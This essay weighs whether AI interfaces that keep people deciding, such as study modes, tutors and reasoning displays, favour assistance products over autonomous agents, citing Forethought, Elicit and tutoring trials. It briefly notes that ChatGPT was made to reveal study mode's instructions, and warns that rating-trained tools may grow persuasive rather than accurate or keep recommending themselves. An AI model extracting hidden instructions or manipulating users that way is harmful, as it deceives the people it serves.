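Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to technologies that endanger them. A government does this when it funds vaccine research and restricts experiments that make viruses more contagious. Forethought, a research group that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, applies the idea to AI in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). It uses the term "differential application development" for bringing forward helpful uses of AI, such as forecasting and negotiation tools.

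Interfaces that strengthen judgment seem to favour assistance products over autonomous agents. Companies can build both on the same model, so a better model improves both, but a better interface might improve only the products in which a person decides. If so, people who want humans to keep making decisions could work on interfaces without making agents more capable.

To state the claim precisely, let ΔP be the value that a new design adds to an assistance product, and ΔG the value that the same design adds to an agent on the same model. The differential edge is

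D = ΔP − ΔG

The strongest version of the claim is that these designs add value to assistance products but none to autonomous agents. "Value" could mean sales, mistakes caught or the skill that users keep, and a design can favour assistance products on one of these measures but not the others. Directly measuring how much more a design adds to assistance products than to agents would take four groups of users, with and without the design for each kind of product. Most of the experiments described so far measure only the value added to assistance products.

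The claim holds if five things are true:

- The design really improves something.
- The improvement lasts as models get better.
- Agents can't get the same improvement.
- Users want the design, or whoever buys the product for them does.
- Rivals can't copy the design cheaply, or their copies still help assistance products as a class.

Warnings and well-placed hedges have helped people reject wrong advice, and a few tutors have produced small gains in skill, but gains in overall accuracy are less common. Showing some improvement is easier than meeting the other conditions.

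### The case for building these tools early

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, concedes that companies will build most of the valuable AI applications soon after they become possible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. But markets leave gaps, and extra work on a less profitable or less obvious tool might bring it forward by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months could decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. They name user interfaces as one thing to work on, since a team with the interface ready can use a new model at once.

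Another advantage of this work is that a team can build a helpful tool without anyone's permission, while slowing down a dangerous one usually takes wide agreement. Building helpful tools also probably does little to speed up AI in general. Forethought argues this about negotiation tools, which would affect the pace of AI research mainly by adding to the hype or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the same should be true of most interfaces.

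The appendices also list ways the work could be wasted. Companies might have soon built the same thing anyway, or AI may soon make it very cheap to build. A new kind of system can also make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought advises choosing applications that the market rewards poorly. Interfaces that make people think fit that description, since users tend to dislike the extra effort. Because low demand gives companies less reason to build them, there is a stronger case for charities and governments to pay, provided that people end up using them.

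None of this favours assistance products over agents as such, since an agent can be protective and an assistance product can help someone plan a fraud. Forethought's list of helpful applications includes automated safety research and automated checks on whether countries are keeping to a treaty, where AI would do most of the work. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) comes closer to favouring assistance. It proposes a Socratic coach for difficult situations, labels for misleading rhetoric, and a program much like a cognitive forcing function that warns people when they are about to do something they might regret. But it also proposes software that bargains on people's behalf.

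Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) draws a more useful distinction, between AI that helps people understand the world, as in forecasting, policy and philosophy, and AI that helps them build new technology, as in coding, biology research and robotics. The essay tentatively suggests that faster progress in understanding would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse. It also suggests that developers could speed up one without the other, because the work differs. People building technology usually find out sooner whether something works, and they can rely more on precise mathematics. People trying to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias.

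The essay advises against work that will soon stop mattering, either because more computing power will solve the problem anyway or because companies already have strong reasons to solve it. This advice rules out many interfaces built around a particular model's weaknesses and favours experiments on which arguments and ways of breaking up a question help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. The research on reasoning displays is partly of this kind, and its findings about what people overlook should outlast the models it used.

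The nonprofit lab Ought had made a similar case a few years earlier for Elicit, its AI research assistant. It wanted AI to be more helpful for long-term forecasting and decision-making than for persuasion or military robotics. Ought's *Elicit* explains why this might not happen by itself. A developer finds out immediately whether a chat persuaded a customer to click "buy", and can train a model on that result, but it takes years to find out whether a plan had bad long-term consequences. Ought therefore built Elicit from small steps that people could understand and supervise, such as searching for papers and summarising them. By the end of 2021, about 1,500 people were using it each month.

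This argument favours products that people supervise, but it concerns how developers build and train the system at least as much as what the user sees. A commenter on Ought's plan doubted that better planning tools would make the world safer, since careless or selfish people could use them too. Ought replied that careless people would notice more unintended consequences if they reasoned better, and that it would prefer to work with more altruistic users. The commenter remained uneasy, pointing out that governments have neglected even predictable dangers such as pandemics.

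### Fast feedback and slow judgment

In an online discussion of Forethought's work, one commenter argues that AI is already speeding up the wrong fields. Models have improved enormously in maths and coding, where software can check answers and developers can train on the results, but much less in philosophy, long-term strategy and economics. The commenter still can't trust an AI to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable. Manipulation, by contrast, gets quick feedback because people respond immediately to flattery and plausible arguments.

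Someone replied that general reasoning should catch up. On this view, models are weak at monitoring their own thinking but have been getting better at it, and researchers are working on several ways to improve it further.

Forecasting provides evidence for both sides. The best bots now perform about as well as professional forecasters, so AI can become good at judgment. But the answers to forecasting questions become known within a few weeks or months, which makes these questions easier to train on than most questions of strategy.

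If the pessimist is right, people will still want help with the decisions that software can't check. That would keep assistance products in demand for longer, though not because of better interfaces. The lack of feedback is also a problem for interface designers. Almost every experiment on these designs used questions with known answers, such as maths problems, mazes and carbohydrate counts, and people will soon need the least help with those. It is much harder to find out whether a for-and-against explanation improved a five-year plan.

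Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that tools for such questions could go wrong without anyone noticing. People are bad at telling whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying, so a tool trained on users' ratings may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Assistance products are especially vulnerable to this because they are meant to influence what people think.

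### The cost of the user's time

An agent that needs no review has an advantage that is hard for any interface to match, which is that it takes up none of the user's time. As before, let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *B* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *c* the effort of checking. Let *q* be the share of mistakes that the user catches. Without review, the expected cost of a task is *pB*. With review, it is

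c + (1−q)pB

Review is therefore worth the time only if *c* is less than *qpB*. Suppose a mistake wastes ten hours and a review takes 20 minutes. The table shows the expected time lost per task, in minutes.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 60 | 6 |
| Review that catches half of the mistakes | 50 | 23 |
| Review that catches 70% of the mistakes | 38 | 22 |

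With the weaker model, review saves time, and the interface that catches more mistakes saves another 12 minutes per task. With the stronger model, that interface saves only about one minute, and leaving the agent unsupervised takes much less time than either kind of review. The stronger model improves every row of the table, with the largest improvement for the unsupervised agent.

The ordinary review, which catches half of the AI's mistakes, is worthwhile as long as the AI is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. Catching 70% of mistakes lowers that threshold to 4.8%, while halving the review time instead lowers it to 3.3%. So a designer who wants people to keep reviewing may achieve more by making review quick than by making it thorough. A quotation next to a claim or a path drawn through a maze speeds up review, whereas a forcing function usually slows it down.

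The calculation leaves out anything the reviewer learns. It also leaves out good work that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and counting that would favour the agent further. The result depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. If a mistake wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, even the ordinary review would be worthwhile for an AI that was wrong only once in 1,500 tasks. Together with the earlier break-even calculation, this suggests that the benefit of an interface lasts mainly where mistakes are very harmful or where people can spot them at a glance.

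### Whether agents can use the same designs

Agents already have many of these designs, including editable plans, lists of assumptions and links to evidence. Developers can use some of them without involving a person. An agent could use its own confidence estimates to select which steps to repeat, or a second model could generate objections to its answer before the agent acts. If the user has information the model lacks, an agent can request it and then continue alone.

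Elicit's history shows how little separates assistance products from autonomous agents. It began as a tool to help researchers reason and is now an independent company that sells a research agent. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes how customers can schedule the agent to work daily or weekly. Every Monday, for example, it might look for new evidence on a cancer therapy, update a summary and report what changed, with links to the sources. The user reviews the result but no longer does the search. According to Elicit, one patent attorney prefers its product because a person reviews the evidence. This customer story comes from the company selling the product, but it suggests that some professionals value review enough to choose a product for it.

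The same screen might still help users of assistance products more. Someone who opens a research assistant expects to make a decision, while someone who starts an agent may hope not to think about the task again. The assistant's user could therefore catch more mistakes when shown the same list of assumptions. This is plausible, but much of the advantage would then come from users' expectations, and a company could lose it by advertising its assistant as a way to save effort.

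Skill is the benefit that agents can't take over. A student who works out an equation with a tutor's help may be able to solve the next one alone, whereas a student whose agent does the homework gets no practice and is no better at maths, however well the agent performs. ΔG is close to zero for skill, as the strong form of the claim requires, but usually not for catching mistakes.

### What people choose

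The largest companies leave the choice to the user. OpenAI lets people switch ChatGPT's study mode on and off during a conversation and presents this as a feature. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* points out that the answers are therefore still readily available. It also describes a test by Common Sense Media, which advises parents, in which testers asked for a paragraph about *To Kill a Mockingbird* with a few typos, so that it would sound like a 14-year-old's work. Ordinary ChatGPT wrote the paragraph, while study mode offered to help the student shape their own answer. A student who wanted the paragraph could still have got it by turning study mode off.

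Students may be able to avoid the work even with study mode on. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes a writing teacher using it for an essay on social media. It started well, encouraging the teacher to pick a side, but then supplied a list of arguments to choose from and a thesis statement with blanks to fill in. When the teacher submitted an opening paragraph, study mode criticised it fairly but added a polished rewrite as an "example", which many students would copy. The teacher found it much better at specific maths questions, where it caught a deliberate mistake and explained the correction. This was one person's experience, but it came more than six months after the launch, so the problem was not limited to a rough first version.

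Evidence on how students behave when guardrails are optional is mostly discouraging. FutureEd describes a growing body of research in which students use AI to skip the work that leads to learning. In the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low, nearly everyone tried the tutor but few used it much. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme, in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and about five in another.

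Low use is common across educational software, not just among tutors that withhold answers. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem" because, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use a program as much as its makers recommend. Usage figures alone can't show whether a student who ignores Khanmigo dislikes its questions or just dislikes doing maths on a computer.

Some students like having to answer. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* reports a comparison between an ordinary worked solution and a method that made students respond at each step. Overall, 78% preferred working step by step. On harder problems, 47.5% found the step-by-step method more useful and 26.7% preferred the worked solution. But both options were ways of learning, and students at home with an assignment due in the morning could also have the AI do it.

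### When someone else sets the default

People who won't choose a demanding tool may still use one if a teacher assigns it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, used Goblins, a maths practice website, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems and could upload their own. An AI tutor helped students step by step, through text, speech or drawings on a virtual whiteboard.

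Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Half is a high share by the standards of learning programs, but two problems a week is a low target. Only 6% of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for such software, so Goblins still has the five-percent problem.

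The comparison can't show that Goblins raised the scores, since students who practise more may have been more motivated to begin with, but it is better evidence about use. Barshay suggests that teachers' control over assignments helped, as it seems to have done with ASSISTments, an older maths platform that got strong results from small amounts of assigned practice. Jing Liu, who led the research, partly credits the design. Students could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and several other languages, and this seemed to reach some who are often hard to engage. Every student who used the site had both the teacher-controlled assignments and this design, so both explanations may be right.

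Software can also set the rules, as NUMI did with its three-in-a-row requirement. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude from that experiment that the value of AI tutoring depends on structure that turns mistakes into learning. Users are unlikely to impose such structure on themselves when they can get a plain answer with one click.

Schools and universities can also judge a product by different standards from their students. When the University of Maryland was considering an AI assistant for all 40,000 of its students, its provost first asked Liu to run the trial that found lower grades. Individual users can hardly run such a test, and their own impressions are unreliable. The students in Turkey, for example, did not notice that a chatbot had set back their learning. An institution that cares about learning could therefore choose a design that its students would rate badly.

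Buying a product for everyone does not ensure that everyone uses its learning mode. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) announced agreements with three institutions, including one that gave 50,000 students and staff at Northeastern University access to Claude. Learning mode was one feature of that package, and students could also use Claude to draft literature reviews. Heymans's *Guided Learning in Gemini* (2025) describes a link to Google's own learning mode that teachers can post in Google Classroom. The link makes the guided version easier to find, but students can open the ordinary chatbot just as easily.

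Schools may also decide they want less AI of any kind. One official told LA School Report that extra help for struggling students in the district has to come from a human teacher.

Employers have weaker reasons to choose these designs, because they are paying for employees' time and most care more about getting the work done than about what employees learn from it. An employer that would be liable for a serious mistake, such as a hospital or law firm, may insist on human review and might pay for an interface that makes it more reliable. But where reviewing many routine decisions is tiresome, automated review can become the default, as it did when Anthropic made it standard for many users of its coding agent.

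Demand for these designs is strongest where a teacher or institution chooses the tool and is responsible for what students learn, and weakest where the person who has to make the effort also chooses the tool.

### How quickly rivals copied learning modes

Within about four months in 2025, three of the largest AI companies released much the same feature:

| Date | Company and feature | Who could use it |
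|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Anthropic, Learning mode | Universities with Claude for Education |
| 29 July | OpenAI, study mode | Anyone logged in to ChatGPT, including on the free plan |
| 6 August | Google, Guided Learning | Users of the Gemini app |
| August | Anthropic, Learning mode | All Claude users |

All three companies described a Socratic mode, and Google's also offered diagrams, videos and quizzes. The last row comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*, which also reports that Anthropic put a version of the mode into Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, and it got the Socratic design about four months after the education product did.

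No company had the feature to itself for long, but the dates don't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. According to Heymans, Google had set up a team in 2022 to work on AI for learning. The basic idea was also familiar from Khanmigo, which had 700,000 users in the school year before these launches.

Part of the reason is that a simple version takes little work to build. Study mode ran on written instructions, which Willison got ChatGPT to reveal the day the feature came out. Google's experience suggests that a good version takes more work. Heymans writes that better prompts weren't enough to make a useful learning tool, so Google trained its LearnLM models and built their abilities into Gemini. A trained model is harder for a rival to copy than a page of instructions, but a company that trains its own models can do similar work, and OpenAI announced plans to do so.

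An early commenter on the plans for Elicit thought that others could replicate the product fairly easily once it was public. A staff member at Ought later predicted that Elicit might be slightly more useful than rival tools for now to people who deliberately look for one-sided evidence, but probably not in the long run.

These designs are likely to become easier to copy. Forethought argues that model quality used to be the main obstacle to good reasoning tools, but that the effort of building them is now a bigger one. Several useful tools could work with today's models if someone built them. As AI takes over more of the development work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build such tools quickly, but users' trust will remain scarce. A company could then keep its lead because people are used to its product, even if a rival's is better. Forethought calls this trust lock-in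 and worries that a mediocre tool might keep recommending itself. The company's commercial advantage would then depend little on how well its product helps people think.

Copying mostly helps assistance products as a class. Students with free ChatGPT accounts got a tutoring mode soon after a few universities did, and competition gives each company some reason to improve its version. However, the companies that offer these modes also offer ordinary answers and agents, often in the same app. A student who signs up for study mode may keep using the app because its agent can write essays. Sales from a learning mode therefore don't necessarily favour assistance over agents, and may even help fund the agents.

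What helps a product sell can also make it worse at supporting users' judgment. Users' ratings are a poor guide to which designs help them find mistakes, so a company that follows those ratings could easily remove the steps that help users most.

The case for assistance products is stronger when the goal is to build human skill. Agents can't practise for the user, and a tutoring design still teaches the students who use it even if every company copies it. But the gains measured so far are small, and they depend on students doing work that many would skip if they could. Schools have the best reason to pay for these products, and they can also assign the work.
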